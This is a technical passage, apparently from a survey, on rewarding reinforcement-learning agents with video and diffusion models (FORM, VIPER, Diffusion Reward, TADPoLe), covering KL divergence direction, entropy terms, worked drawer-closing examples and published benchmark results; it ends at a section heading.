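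They also compute the best policy exactly for a small problem in which the expert takes actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never takes $c$. The agent can always take $a$, always take $b$, or follow a mixed policy that takes $a$ and $b$ occasionally and $c$ the rest of the time. If the mixed policy takes $a$ and $b$ 10% of the time each, its forward divergence is 1.61, while always taking $a$ has an infinite forward divergence. Minimizing the forward divergence therefore selects a policy that takes the wrong action 80% of the time. The reverse divergence is infinite for the mixed policy and 0.69 for always taking $a$. In their computations, minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as GAIL does, also led to the mixed policy. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes that researchers often prefer the reverse direction for imitation because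 such averaging can be dangerous.

However, minimizing the reverse divergence doesn't force an agent to drop a behavior. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the mode seeking it is known for arises when the learner can represent only simple distributions. A flexible policy can match several peaks with either direction of the divergence. So when an agent with a flexible policy and a likelihood reward keeps only one method, the missing entropy term is a more likely cause than the direction.

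An agent that learns from videos by trial and error also has a practical reason to use the reverse direction, because it can estimate the average from its own attempts. The forward direction would require the probability that the agent would produce each demonstration video. Behavioral cloning doesn't need that probability when the demonstrations include actions, because it can maximize the probability of each recorded action instead.

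### When dropping a behavior does harm

If pushing and gripping both close the drawer, an agent that always pushes still does what its user needs. Ke and colleagues argue that one demonstrated mode is enough for many tasks, and that trying to learn every mode can be very slow.

Mode seeking can outperform the demonstrators. Millidge and colleagues discuss experiments in which one option wins 90% of the time and the other wins 10%, and people often choose each option about as often as it wins. Someone who does this wins 82% of the time, whereas someone who always chooses the better option wins 90%. Likewise, if the 40% who grip the handle often lose hold of it, an agent that matches the distribution will copy their failures at the same rate.

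Dropping a behavior does harm when circumstances change. An agent that only pushes has no practiced alternative if someone leaves a box against the drawer front. Dropping behaviors also does harm when variety is part of the goal, as in the search for new molecules, one of the applications that Sinha and colleagues test. A varied agent may also find better solutions during training because it keeps trying different things. The likelihood reward favors the more probable behavior, even if another closes the drawer more reliably.

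### FORM: a second model for the agent

The entropy term is hard to compute because it depends on how probable the agent's own videos are. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, estimate it with a second predictive model. Their method, FORM (Future Observation Reward Model), gives the agent the reward

$$r_t = \log p_D(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) - \log p_I(x_t \mid x_{t-1}),$$

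where $p_D$ predicts the demonstrators' next observation and $p_I$ predicts the agent's (the $I$ stands for "imitator"). The average of this reward over the agent's behavior, summed over an episode, is minus the reverse KL divergence.

If the agent pushes 90% of the time, a push earns a reward of ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 and a grip earns ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. The rarer method earns a higher reward, so the agent uses it more often. At the 60/40 split, both rewards are zero and neither method is favored.

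Jaegle and colleagues first train the demonstrator model on the experts' observations and freeze it. The agent then starts to act, and a second model keeps learning from the agent's recent attempts while the policy improves. This second model learns only to predict the agent's next observation and, unlike a GAIL discriminator, doesn't compete with the agent.

In 2021, Jaegle and colleagues tested FORM on 13 DeepMind Control tasks, with 1,000 demonstrations per task and a maximum score of 1,000. The models received joint positions, velocities and similar measurements instead of images. The main baseline was GAIfO, a version of GAIL for demonstrations without actions, tested with and without a gradient penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply. Another baseline, behavioral cloning from observations (BCO), infers the missing actions and copies them.

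| Method | Average of 13 tasks | Reacher Hard | Cheetah Run | Humanoid Stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 914 | 981 | 931 | 906 |
| FORM | 860 | 957 | 828 | 705 |
| GAIfO with gradient penalty | 864 | 784 | 921 | 856 |
| GAIfO | 610 | 819 | 608 | 5 |
| BCO | 235 | 940 | 76 | 10 |

FORM scored much higher than plain GAIfO but about the same as GAIfO with a gradient penalty. A variant that also limits how much information the discriminator can use averaged 880. These scores don't show whether FORM matches a distribution, because the demonstrations for each task came from a single trained agent and the tests measured only task reward, which could be high even if an agent left out half of what the expert did.

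### Irrelevant features

FORM's advantage was clearest when the observations contained information irrelevant to the task. Jaegle and colleagues added 8 or 16 binary digits to each observation and kept them constant during an episode. In the demonstrations, the digits came from a fixed pool of patterns, but the agent could encounter any pattern. With 8 digits and a pool of 10 patterns, 246 of the 256 possible patterns never appeared in a demonstration.

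With eight digits, FORM maintained its performance as the pool shrank to ten patterns, but the performance of GAIfO with a gradient penalty had dropped significantly by that point. With 16 digits, GAIfO deteriorated badly even with a pool of 100 patterns, while FORM still did well on most tasks, though not on Humanoid Stand.

GAIfO's discriminator estimates whether a whole observation came from the experts. A pattern that never occurs in the demonstrations lets the discriminator distinguish the agent from the experts, so the agent's reward is low however well it moves. FORM instead bases the reward on how probable the next observation is given the current one. The current observation already contains the pattern, so the model only has to predict that the pattern will stay the same.

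VIPER also conditions on earlier frames, but lighting still strongly affects its reward. Conditioning on the past evidently isn't enough to keep irrelevant details from affecting an image model's reward. Jaegle and colleagues expected images to be harder than the measurements they used.

### Behavior that the demonstrators never showed

A perfect model of the demonstrators creates a further problem early in the agent's training. If no demonstrator knocked the drawer sideways, the model gives that event zero probability, and a single such accident by the agent makes the reverse divergence infinite. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same problem in language model training when the target distribution gives invalid answers zero probability. It argues that the forward divergence could avoid this but would require samples from the target or a good approximation to it.

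Real models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but they can come close. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model of the demonstrator's actions was made more and more certain while its average prediction stayed fixed. As the model's certainty grew, the KL terms and the gradients exploded, training became unstable and the agent's returns fell.

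Jaegle and colleagues likewise found that FORM needs moderate regularization, probably to keep the demonstrator's log-likelihood from falling toward minus infinity on unfamiliar transitions. For example, they trained the models to predict several steps ahead as well as the next one. On Humanoid Run, the agent scored 266 with one-step training and 616 with training on up to five steps. A model's training likelihood also poorly predicted how well an agent would learn from it, so they had to train an agent to find out.

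### VIPER's exploration bonus

Escontrela and colleagues derive VIPER's reward from the same reverse divergence, but they don't train a model of the agent's videos and use the exploration bonus in place of the entropy term. With DreamerV3, the bonus is Plan2Explore, which rewards disagreement between several learned models of the environment. With DrQ, another learning algorithm, it is random network distillation.

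An exploration bonus shrinks as the agent learns, but entropy need not. Millidge and colleagues split the entropy of an agent's observations into information gain, which is what the observations teach the agent about hidden quantities, and the noise that would remain even if the agent knew them. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) classifies Plan2Explore as a form of information gain about a model's parameters. Once the arm has pushed and gripped many times, the models agree about both methods and the bonus for each is close to zero, but the entropy of a 60/40 split is still 0.67.

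Late in training, then, a VIPER agent's reward is almost purely likelihood, which gives it little incentive to keep gripping the handle. FORM's second term doesn't fade, because it continues to reward a method more for as long as that method is rare. A weight of $\beta = 1$ also has no special meaning in VIPER, since disagreement between models isn't measured in nats and the formula $q \propto p^{1/\beta}$ doesn't apply.

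The bonus still matters a great deal in practice. When Escontrela and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero in their 2023 ablation on the control tasks, the agents' behavior collapsed, and performance improved as they raised the weight toward 1. This fits the theory, but the bonus may instead have helped by keeping the agents from settling on mediocre routines, which doesn't require matching a distribution. The ablation measured task performance, not variety, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

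### Agents that start from a trained policy

Much of the later theory concerns language models, which enter reinforcement learning with a trained policy. Developers usually penalize the KL divergence from that reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, instead of rewarding entropy directly. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze the standard result for the optimum,

$$q(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

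where $R$ is the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives the approach a statistical reading, and warns that maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model's distribution collapse.

The formula also applies to a robot that starts from a trained policy and learns from a likelihood reward. With $R = \log p$, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, p(x)^{1/\beta}$. If the robot initially grips the handle 90% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ it ends up gripping 86% of the time and pushing 14%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the likelihood dominates and these shares are roughly reversed. To reach the demonstrators' 60/40 split at $\beta = 1$, the reward must also subtract $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which cancels the effect of the starting policy.

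GX-Chen and colleagues use a similar correction, which increases the reward of good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. It made the outputs of language models and models of molecules better and more varied. Sinha and colleagues instead divide the reward of each outcome by how often it occurs in the current batch, so that the agent produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good targets, this reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. Neither correction transfers directly to video. The first requires a threshold for what counts as good, and the second requires counting repeated outcomes, but no two videos are identical.

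Training may also fail to reproduce the demonstrators' behavior even when the objective has the correct optimum. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) finds that sampling noise can build up over many rounds of reinforcement learning and make the target distribution less varied. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a distribution-matching term to language model training and reports that it prevents collapse. No comparable test exists for agents trained with video rewards.

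### When the environment is random

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent controls everything in the video. In a random environment, it controls only part of the entropy, because some of the variation occurs whatever it does. Escontrela and colleagues warn that a video reward may then lead the agent to prefer situations where the video model is least uncertain.

Suppose a small light near the drawer is in view only when the arm pushes the front, and in each of ten frames it is on or off at random with equal probability. Even a perfect model gives each of those frames a probability of at most 0.5, so pushing lowers the log-likelihood by 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 nats. Under the pure likelihood reward, the agent now grips the handle, although the light has nothing to do with closing the drawer.

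The full KL objective compensates for the random light, which lowers the likelihood by 6.9 but raises the entropy of the agent's videos by the same amount, so the best split remains 60/40. With $\beta = 0.5$, the objective recovers only half of the loss, and the share of pushes falls from 69% to 0.2%. FORM compensates fully because its two models are equally uncertain about the light, so their predictions cancel. Plan2Explore does not compensate. Once all its models have learned that the light is random, they make the same predictions and the bonus is zero.

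Rewarding the entropy of the agent's actions, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do, doesn't help either. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that an agent with this bonus matches a target in which the probability of each sequence is its probability under the environment's dynamics multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. With a likelihood reward, the second factor already includes the randomness of the environment, so the light is counted twice. At $\beta = 1$, the agent would push only about 0.15% of the time.

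Levine also describes the opposite mistake. If an algorithm infers the best actions by assuming that everything turned out well, it treats luck as something the agent can control. Suppose a hard shove has a 10% chance of a reward of 0 and a 90% chance of −20, while a gentle push always gets −5. The shove's average reward is −18, but the algorithm values it at about ln 0.1 = −2.3 and so chooses it. Holding the environment's dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change corrects this, because the algorithm then values each action by its average reward.

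Sometimes no policy can match the demonstrators. If the light in the agent's room is always on, every push produces a video with less variation than the demonstrations. Each of the ten frames adds ln 2 to the divergence, so even an agent that minimizes the exact KL divergence pushes only about 0.15% of the time. Matching can also fail if the policy always takes the same action in the same state. In a fully predictable environment with a fixed starting state, such a policy can produce only one video, so its entropy is always zero. Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing likelihood, and the best the agent can do in the drawer example is to push every time.

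## What does conditional entropy measure, and why reward it?

A video model can also score an agent without using the frame the agent has just produced. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) rewards the agent when the model makes nearly the same prediction every time from the agent's recent frames. (This is a different team from the one behind *Diffusion Imitation from Observation*.) The method estimates the conditional entropy of the model's predictions and uses the negative of that estimate as the reward.

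A video model trained only on expert clips has many examples of what follows an expert's movement, so its predictions after such a movement should agree with one another. It has no examples of what follows a movement that no expert makes, so its predictions in that case should vary widely. If so, an agent that keeps the variation low will stay close to what the experts did.

### How much the predictions vary

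Huang and colleagues tested this in 2023 on seven simulated MetaWorld tasks. They replaced some of an expert's actions with random ones, gave the resulting frames to a trained video diffusion model as history, and measured how similar the model's continuations were to one another. They used three standard measures of image similarity. SSIM and PSNR rise as images become more alike, while LPIPS, a distance computed from a neural network's features, falls.

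| Random actions in the history | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (expert) | 0.941 | 29.91 | 0.0171 |
| 25% | 0.901 | 26.01 | 0.0371 |
| 50% | 0.894 | 25.65 | 0.0421 |
| 75% | 0.844 | 22.60 | 0.0645 |
| 100% | 0.829 | 22.25 | 0.0597 |

On average, the predictions become more varied as the behavior gets worse, and the LPIPS distance more than doubles with the first 25% of random actions. But the LPIPS values are widely scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.0166 for expert histories and 0.0304 at 25% random actions, so the scores of many individual histories must overlap. The expert histories also came from the model's training data, so the first row may partly reflect memorization. On 15 tasks that the model had not trained on, expert behavior still tended to earn more reward than random behavior, though the differences were smaller.

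### From two frames to a reward

For a history $z_c$, the quantity to estimate is

$$-H(p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_c)) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_c)}\left[\log p_\theta(z \mid z_c)\right].$$

In this formula, the model generates the next frame $z$ and then computes how probable $z$ was under its own predictions, whereas VIPER computes the probability of the frame that the agent produced.

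Diffusion Reward first compresses each 64-by-64-pixel image into an 8-by-8 grid of tokens, using the same kind of autoencoder as VIPER. Its video model is VQ-Diffusion, a diffusion model for tokens, and the history it uses is the tokens of just two past frames. Gaussian noise makes little sense for tokens, which are entries in a list, so VQ-Diffusion adds noise by replacing tokens with random ones. To predict a frame, the model starts from 64 random tokens and turns them into a plausible frame over ten denoising steps.

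A diffusion model does not provide the probability of the finished frame directly. Huang and colleagues therefore use the ratio behind the variational bound, the lower bound on log-likelihood described earlier:

$$r^{\text{ce}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \frac{p_\theta(\tilde z^{0:T} \mid z_c)}{q(\tilde z^{1:T} \mid \tilde z^{0})}.$$

Here $\tilde z^{0:T}$ is the whole path from random tokens ($\tilde z^T$) to the finished frame ($\tilde z^0$). The numerator is the probability that the model follows this path, and the denominator is the probability that the noising process takes the finished frame back along it. If denoising reversed noising exactly, the ratio would reduce to the probability of the finished frame. A real model doesn't reverse it exactly, so the reward only approximates the negative entropy.

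The number of samples, $M$, is 1, which makes the estimate very noisy. With the earlier 60/40 split between pushing and gripping, the true value is −0.67, but a single sample gives −0.51 when the model generates a push and −0.92 when it generates a grip. The same history can therefore receive different rewards on different visits. More samples would reduce this noise but slow down training. On one task, Huang and colleagues measured 86.4 frames per second with one sample and 45.9 with four, compared with 102.6 for VIPER.

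The last step is standardization. The typical size of the entropy differs a great deal between tasks, partly because the objects and their motions differ. Diffusion Reward subtracts the mean reward over the expert videos and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\bar r^{\text{ce}} = \frac{r^{\text{ce}} - \text{mean}_{\text{expert}}}{\text{std}_{\text{expert}}}.$$

A value of 0 means a history is about as predictable as the average expert history, and a value of −2 means it is two standard deviations less predictable.

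### The other two terms

The agent receives more than the entropy reward. The full formula is

$$r = (1 - \alpha)\, \bar r^{\text{ce}} + \alpha\, r^{\text{rnd}} + \beta\, r^{\text{sparse}},$$

where $r^{\text{rnd}}$ is an exploration bonus from random network distillation and $r^{\text{sparse}}$ is the environment's own success signal, 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Huang and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ throughout and $\alpha = 0.95$ on every task but one, so the entropy reward has a weight of only 0.05. The exception is a task where a robot hand must turn a pen, because the exploration bonus encouraged the hand to drop it. There they set $\alpha = 0$.

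The two learned terms oppose each other, because the entropy reward is meant to penalize the unfamiliar states that the exploration bonus favors. Huang and colleagues interpret the entropy reward as narrowing the wide search that the bonus encourages. In an ablation on two tasks, values of $\alpha$ around 0.95 worked best, and performance dropped sharply when either term dominated. The weights do not give each term's share of the reward, since the bonus has a different scale and fades during training.

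The success signal matters too. In a 2023 experiment, performance on the harder tasks fell sharply without it, except on a door-opening task. The researchers suggest that an open door is also a novel sight, so the exploration bonus already rewards success on that task.

### Results with a success signal

The main experiments, also from 2023, cover the seven MetaWorld tasks and three from Adroit, where a simulated hand opens a door, hammers a nail or turns a pen. Scripted policies produced the 20 demonstration videos for each MetaWorld task, and trained agents produced the 50 for each Adroit task. Huang and colleagues used the same learning algorithm and success signal for all the methods and ran each method five times.

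Diffusion Reward performed 38% better than the best baseline on MetaWorld and 35% better on Adroit. The baselines included the success signal alone, the success signal with the exploration bonus, an image-based version of AMP, and VIPER. VIPER did worse than both AMP and the exploration bonus. Huang and colleagues suspected that VIPER's log-likelihoods varied so much in scale that they outweighed the exploration bonus, so they tested a standardized version. This version did better than the original, especially on the pen task and on pushing a coffee mug, but still did worse than Diffusion Reward.

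Diffusion Reward then tested the frozen video model on five MetaWorld tasks absent from its training videos. The method learned these tasks faster than the baselines, and on three further tasks it mostly outperformed VIPER. However, the video model receives no label or description of the task. When an arm faces an unfamiliar object, the entropy reward can favor the way experts generally reach and grasp, but the information about whether to open or close the object still comes from the success signal.

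Huang and colleagues also tested the reward models on a real robot that had to press a button. They trained the models on 50 expert videos, used them to label recorded robot data, and trained policies only on those recordings. Diffusion Reward produced clearly higher success rates than VIPER, and its policy could press the button in a new position. The test covered one simple task and did not involve learning by trial and error.

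### Entropy compared with likelihood

Diffusion Reward replaces VIPER's transformer with a diffusion model and its likelihood reward with an entropy reward. To separate the effects of the two changes, Huang and colleagues tested all four combinations of model and reward. They kept the same image encoder and ran each combination three times on Adroit's door and hammer tasks. The diffusion model with the entropy reward did best. They conclude that the diffusion model produced more informative rewards and that entropy guided exploration better than likelihood did.

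Huang and colleagues' explanation is that likelihood gives too little reward to new examples of good behavior. For the seven MetaWorld tasks, they compared expert videos from the training set, new expert videos, and videos in which a quarter of the actions were random. The likelihood reward was markedly lower for the new expert videos than for the training videos, although both showed optimal behavior. Entropy rewards were nearly as high for the new expert videos as for the training videos, and the diffusion model strengthened this effect.

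For example, suppose the drawer is slightly to the left of its position in the training videos, and the model confidently predicts the gripper in the old position. The actual frame then gets a low likelihood. The entropy reward remains high because the model's predictions still agree with one another, even though they are wrong. The leniency helps here, but it would also apply to a bad movement that led to confident wrong predictions. On Adroit, the diffusion model's rewards for partly random behavior were higher than the transformer's.

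Some of the advantage may come from noise. When Huang and colleagues removed the randomness from the denoising process, so that the same history always produced the same reward, performance dropped to about the level of the diffusion model with a likelihood reward. They argue that random variation in the reward helps the agent explore. Using four samples instead of one should give a better estimate of the entropy, but learning stalled partway, though the agents eventually did well. If the benefit came only from measuring entropy, a better estimate should not have slowed learning.

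However, the noise experiment doesn't cleanly separate the explanations, because without randomness the model generates one fixed frame per history, and the log-probability of that frame no longer estimates an entropy. Adding similar noise to a likelihood reward would have separated them, but the ablations don't include this.

Results for other settings suggest that the model works best when it is neither too weak nor too closely fitted to the expert videos. Around 10 denoising steps worked better than 2 or 20. One or two past frames were enough, and performance declined slightly with four or eight, perhaps because the model overfitted to the expert videos. VIPER, in contrast, benefited from longer contexts.

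### Familiar or merely predictable?

The entropy reward depends on the history, not on the frame that follows. In the fork below, 60% of experts push the drawer front, 39% grip the handle, and 1% swing the arm away before trying again. If the model predicts exactly these probabilities, the conditional entropy is 0.72 whatever the agent does next. The values are before standardization.

| What the agent does next | Likelihood reward | Entropy reward at the fork |
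|---|---|---|
| Pushes the front | −0.51 | −0.72 |
| Grips the handle | −0.94 | −0.72 |
| Swings away | −4.61 | −0.72 |

The agent's choice does affect later rewards, because the frame it produces becomes part of the history. In Huang and colleagues' algorithm, the reward stored with an action uses only the two frames before the current one, so a movement first affects the reward two steps later. An agent that plans ahead can still learn despite this short delay. But the swing away earns a lower reward only if the frames after it make the model uncertain. If the arm stops and the model confidently predicts that it will stay there, the reward goes up.

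At the fork, entropy has an advantage over likelihood because it does not favor the more common method. After the fork, the reward depends on how predictable each method is. Suppose the pushes continue along several slightly different paths, with an entropy of 0.5 per frame, while the grips all look alike, with an entropy of 0.1 per frame. Over ten frames, pushing earns −5 and gripping −1. The agent learns to grip, although most experts push and both methods close the drawer.

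The agent may do better still by avoiding the fork. Suppose an expert video has four moments, with an entropy of 0.72 at the fork and 0.1 at the other three. After standardization, the reward is −1.73 at the fork and 0.58 at each of the other moments, so the rewards for the whole video sum to zero. An agent that waits in a place where the entropy is always 0.1 earns 0.58 at every step. In general, standardization gives the average expert frame a reward of zero, so an agent earns a positive reward for as long as it stays in any situation that is more predictable than average.

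At a weight of 0.05, 100 steps of waiting add up to a reward of 2.9, more than a single success reward of 1. The exploration bonus discourages waiting, and an agent that has already shut the drawer may also have a predictable view. But the entropy term does not distinguish an arm that waits after finishing from one that never started.

Entropy combines two kinds of uncertainty: the model may be uncertain because the history is unfamiliar, or because the experts did different things next. Diffusion Reward is meant to penalize the first but also penalizes the second. Disagreement between several models, as in Plan2Explore, would separate them better, since the models can all predict the same 60/40 split between two outcomes. Even unfamiliar histories don't guarantee high entropy, because the model never trains on them and its predictions depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

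Perturbed expert videos show some of this ambiguity in practice. In the DiTaR study, Li and colleagues reordered the frames of MetaWorld videos, and Diffusion Reward's score changed by at most 0.6%. When they duplicated frames, so that the scene repeatedly stopped changing, the score rose by 0.9% on videos from the Bridge robot dataset and by 6.8% on their own real-robot videos. It also rose by about 7% on the real-robot videos when they repeated a segment or made the motion drift backward. VIPER's reward also increased with duplicated frames, so entropy-based rewards are not the only ones that rise when the scene stays still.

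Yet heavy lighting changes altered the score by 39.3% on MetaWorld, and a shifted camera altered it by 42.8%, though the robot's behavior was the same. Together with the frame-order results, this suggests that the reward depended more on how a scene looked than on whether the task was progressing.

The same problem may have appeared in the original experiments. On two door-opening tasks, the reward for expert videos dropped near the end. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modeling how a door moves. An agent in this situation loses reward just as it reaches the most important part of the task, opening the door, because that part is the hardest to predict.

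### Later tests

Later comparisons agree that the entropy reward is weak without a success signal, though most come from researchers testing their own methods. *TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained agents without that signal on eight MetaWorld tasks for two million steps. Both Diffusion Reward and VIPER failed on most of the tasks. Diffusion Reward's agent learned to close a door, then lost the ability as training continued. According to *TeViR*, rewards of this kind reduce uncertainty about the next image but give little guidance toward a distant goal.

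Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, also compared rewards without a success signal, on 12 MetaWorld tasks with only 500,000 steps. Their method, which gives an agent generated videos to follow, clearly outperformed Diffusion Reward and the other baselines on ten tasks. One exception was closing a drawer, which all the baselines learned well. The waiting arm in the example above is therefore a possible but not inevitable outcome of the reward. A simple task may give the agent enough chances to find the demonstrated behavior.

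Chen and colleagues found that, with the success signal restored, agents trained with Diffusion Reward could learn harder tasks such as opening a door or a drawer, where agents trained on the success signal alone made little progress. They learned slowly, though, within the limit of one million steps. This supports the more modest claim that the entropy reward can help an agent discover how to succeed.

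The comparison by Li and colleagues is much less favorable. They followed the released code for Diffusion Reward, but adding this reward lowered success even more than adding VIPER did, reversing the 2023 ranking. Average success was 13.1% on the 12 MetaWorld tasks and 30.8% on the four ManiSkill tasks, compared with 56.8% and 74.6% without any learned reward. Diffusion Reward beat VIPER only on the real robot, by 26.7% to 16.7%, but the difference was just three successes in 30 trials.

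In the MetaWorld experiments, the learned reward hurt performance a great deal despite its small weight. On ten of the 12 tasks, Li and colleagues used the original weights of 0.05 for the learned reward and 0.95 for exploration, and they kept the exploration setting the same in the runs without a learned reward. This may be because small rewards for predictable scenes add up over a 250-step episode. Unfamiliar scenes may also lie many standard deviations below the expert average, in which case even a weight of 0.05 can discourage exploration.

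The two sets of experiments differ in ways that could matter. They used mostly different tasks, and the original agents repeated each MetaWorld action three times, while the agents in the later study performed each action once. Without the repeats, two consecutive frames cover less motion, so a two-frame history may contain less information about what the arm is doing. No published test varies the number of repeats while keeping the tasks fixed.

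Results elsewhere also depend heavily on the task. In *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Diffusion Reward scored 776 on a task where a one-legged body must stand, compared with 646 for the environment's own reward. On a task where a two-legged body must walk, Diffusion Reward scored only 28, compared with 640 for the environment's reward. A reward for predictability could plausibly favor standing over walking, but the experiment does not establish that this caused the difference.

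Zhang and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Dream2Reward*, that likelihood and conditional uncertainty mainly evaluate the generator, while an agent needs feedback on the motion it carried out. The objection applies more fully to entropy than to likelihood, because a likelihood reward at least compares the model's prediction with the agent's next frame. The Dream2Reward score also makes that comparison, so an arm that stops halfway to the drawer loses reward even if the model predicts with complete confidence what should happen next.

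## How can a text-conditioned diffusion model score behavior from a description?

VIPER and Diffusion Reward both need expert videos. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the videos with a short written description, such as "a person kneeling". Its method, TADPoLe, uses a frozen text-to-image diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, to score how well each frame of the agent's behavior fits the description. The model was trained on captioned images from the internet, and TADPoLe does not train it on the agent's environment.

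### From a frame to a reward

After each action, the simulator renders the new frame $o$. TADPoLe adds random noise $\epsilon$ to it and runs the network twice on the noisy result, once with the prompt $y$ and once without. Call the two noise predictions $\hat\epsilon_y$ and $\hat\epsilon$. The reward combines an alignment term and a reconstruction term:

$$r^{\text{align}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \hat\epsilon \rVert^2, \qquad r^{\text{rec}} = \lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \epsilon \rVert^2.$$

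The alignment term measures how much the prompt changes the prediction, and the reconstruction term measures how much the prompt reduces the denoising error. TADPoLe never generates an image, so each reward takes only two passes through the network.

Suppose the noise on three pixels is 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2, and the model without a prompt predicts 0.3, −0.7 and 0.4. The prompt could then change the prediction in a helpful or a harmful way:

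| Effect of the prompt | Prediction with the prompt | Alignment term | Reconstruction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps the model | 0.4, −0.9, 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Misleads the model | 0.2, −0.5, 0.6 | 0.09 | −0.33 |

Luo and colleagues expect the alignment term to be large when the frame fits the prompt. Without a prompt, the model moves the noisy image toward the nearest plausible picture. If the model detects something in the image that the prompt describes, adding the prompt shifts its prediction toward that particular picture, so the predictions with and without the prompt differ. If it detects nothing relevant, the prompt should make little difference.

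However, the alignment term has the same value in both rows of the table because it doesn't measure whether the prompt improved the prediction. In one of the paper's illustrations, the prompt is "a dog walking" and the frame shows a collapsed dog, which Stable Diffusion tends to redraw upright. That correction also changes the prediction, so a frame that contradicts the prompt could have a high alignment term. The reconstruction term should penalize such a frame, because an upright dog is a poor reconstruction of it.

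### A likelihood ratio and a heuristic

The reconstruction term has a precise link to probability. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show that for an ideal denoiser,

$$\log p(o \mid y) - \log p(o) = \frac{1}{2} \int \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\left[\lVert \hat\epsilon - \epsilon \rVert^2 - \lVert \hat\epsilon_y - \epsilon \rVert^2\right] d\lambda,$$

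where $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. The expression in brackets is the reconstruction term. TADPoLe computes it for one random draw at one noise level, which gives a rough sample of one part of the integral.

A simulated robot looks unlike most pictures on the internet, so its frames are improbable whatever the prompt. This would distort a reward based on the denoising error alone, but it lowers both log-probabilities equally, so the subtraction cancels it. If the prompt makes a frame ten times as probable, the difference is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, however strange the frame looks.

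By Bayes' rule, the same difference equals $\log p(y \mid o) - \log p(y)$. The prompt is fixed during training, so $\log p(y)$ is constant and the reward is highest for frames from which the prompt is easiest to guess. The agent may therefore prefer a distinctive behavior to a common one. Suppose that 60% of pictures of robots closing drawers show a push and 40% show a grip, while among all robot pictures, 6% show such a push and 1% show such a grip. The prompt makes the push 10 times as probable, for a reward of 2.3, and the grip 40 times as probable, for a reward of 3.7. The agent is therefore rewarded more for gripping, even though pushing is more likely given the prompt and would earn more under a likelihood reward.

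The cancellation also complicates the paper's explanation of the reconstruction term, which Luo and colleagues included to encourage natural-looking behavior. If the prompt raises the probability of a graceful pose and an awkward one by the same factor, both get the same ratio. The ratio can still favor natural movement indirectly, since most pictures captioned "walking" show people walking normally.

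The alignment term is a heuristic. Expanding the squares shows how it relates to the reconstruction term:

$$r^{\text{rec}} = r^{\text{align}} + 2(\hat\epsilon - \hat\epsilon_y) \cdot (\hat\epsilon_y - \epsilon).$$

Kong and colleagues prove that the last term averages to zero for an ideal denoiser and real pairs of images and captions, so the two reward terms have the same average over such pairs, although they can differ for any single image. But an agent's frame and its user's prompt are not a real pair, especially early in training, when the frame usually shows something other than what the prompt describes. In the second row of the table, the last term is −0.42. The alignment term is never negative, so it cannot show that a prompt makes a frame less likely.

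Kong and colleagues found that the squared difference between predictions, taken over many noise levels, gives steadier estimates than the difference between errors. In 2023, they also used the squared difference to match images with captions when the wrong captions misstated the relation between objects. Its accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 50.0% for an earlier method based on denoising error.

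### Noise level, scaling and weights

TADPoLe picks a random noise level between 400 and 500 on a scale of 1,000. At low levels, the picture is nearly intact, so the model can recover it without the prompt. At very high levels, so little of the picture remains that the predictions with and without the prompt fill in the same general structure, so the prompt matters most at levels in between. Li and colleagues' 2023 diffusion classifier was also most accurate near level 500 when it used only one noise level.

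The reward passes each term through a function called symlog before adding them:

$$r = \text{symlog}(w_1 r^{\text{align}}) + \text{symlog}(w_2 r^{\text{rec}}), \qquad \text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x) \ln(1 + |x|).$$

Symlog compresses large values and keeps their sign, so a few extreme frames can't dominate training. With $w_1 = 2{,}000$, alignment terms of 0.0005 and 0.005 become 1 and 10 after weighting, then 0.69 and 2.40 after symlog.

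In a 2024 ablation with three runs per setting, a humanoid learning to walk scored 226 with symlog, 135 when the terms were standardized instead, and 5 with no transformation. The comparison is somewhat biased toward symlog, because Luo and colleagues chose the weights while using symlog and did not adjust them for the alternatives.

They set $w_1$ to 2,000 and $w_2$ to 200. Swapping the two weights lowered the walking score from 226 to 2.7 but the standing score only from 262 to 250. Walking thus seems to depend on giving the heuristic term enough weight, even though the other term is better justified in theory. The weights don't directly show each term's share of the reward, however, because the two terms have different typical sizes.

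Luo and colleagues chose these weights by measuring how well the humanoid stood and walked according to the environment's own reward. The agents never saw that reward, but tuning the method required it. The same weights then worked for the dog, which is better evidence that a user could apply the method to a new body.

### Scoring short clips

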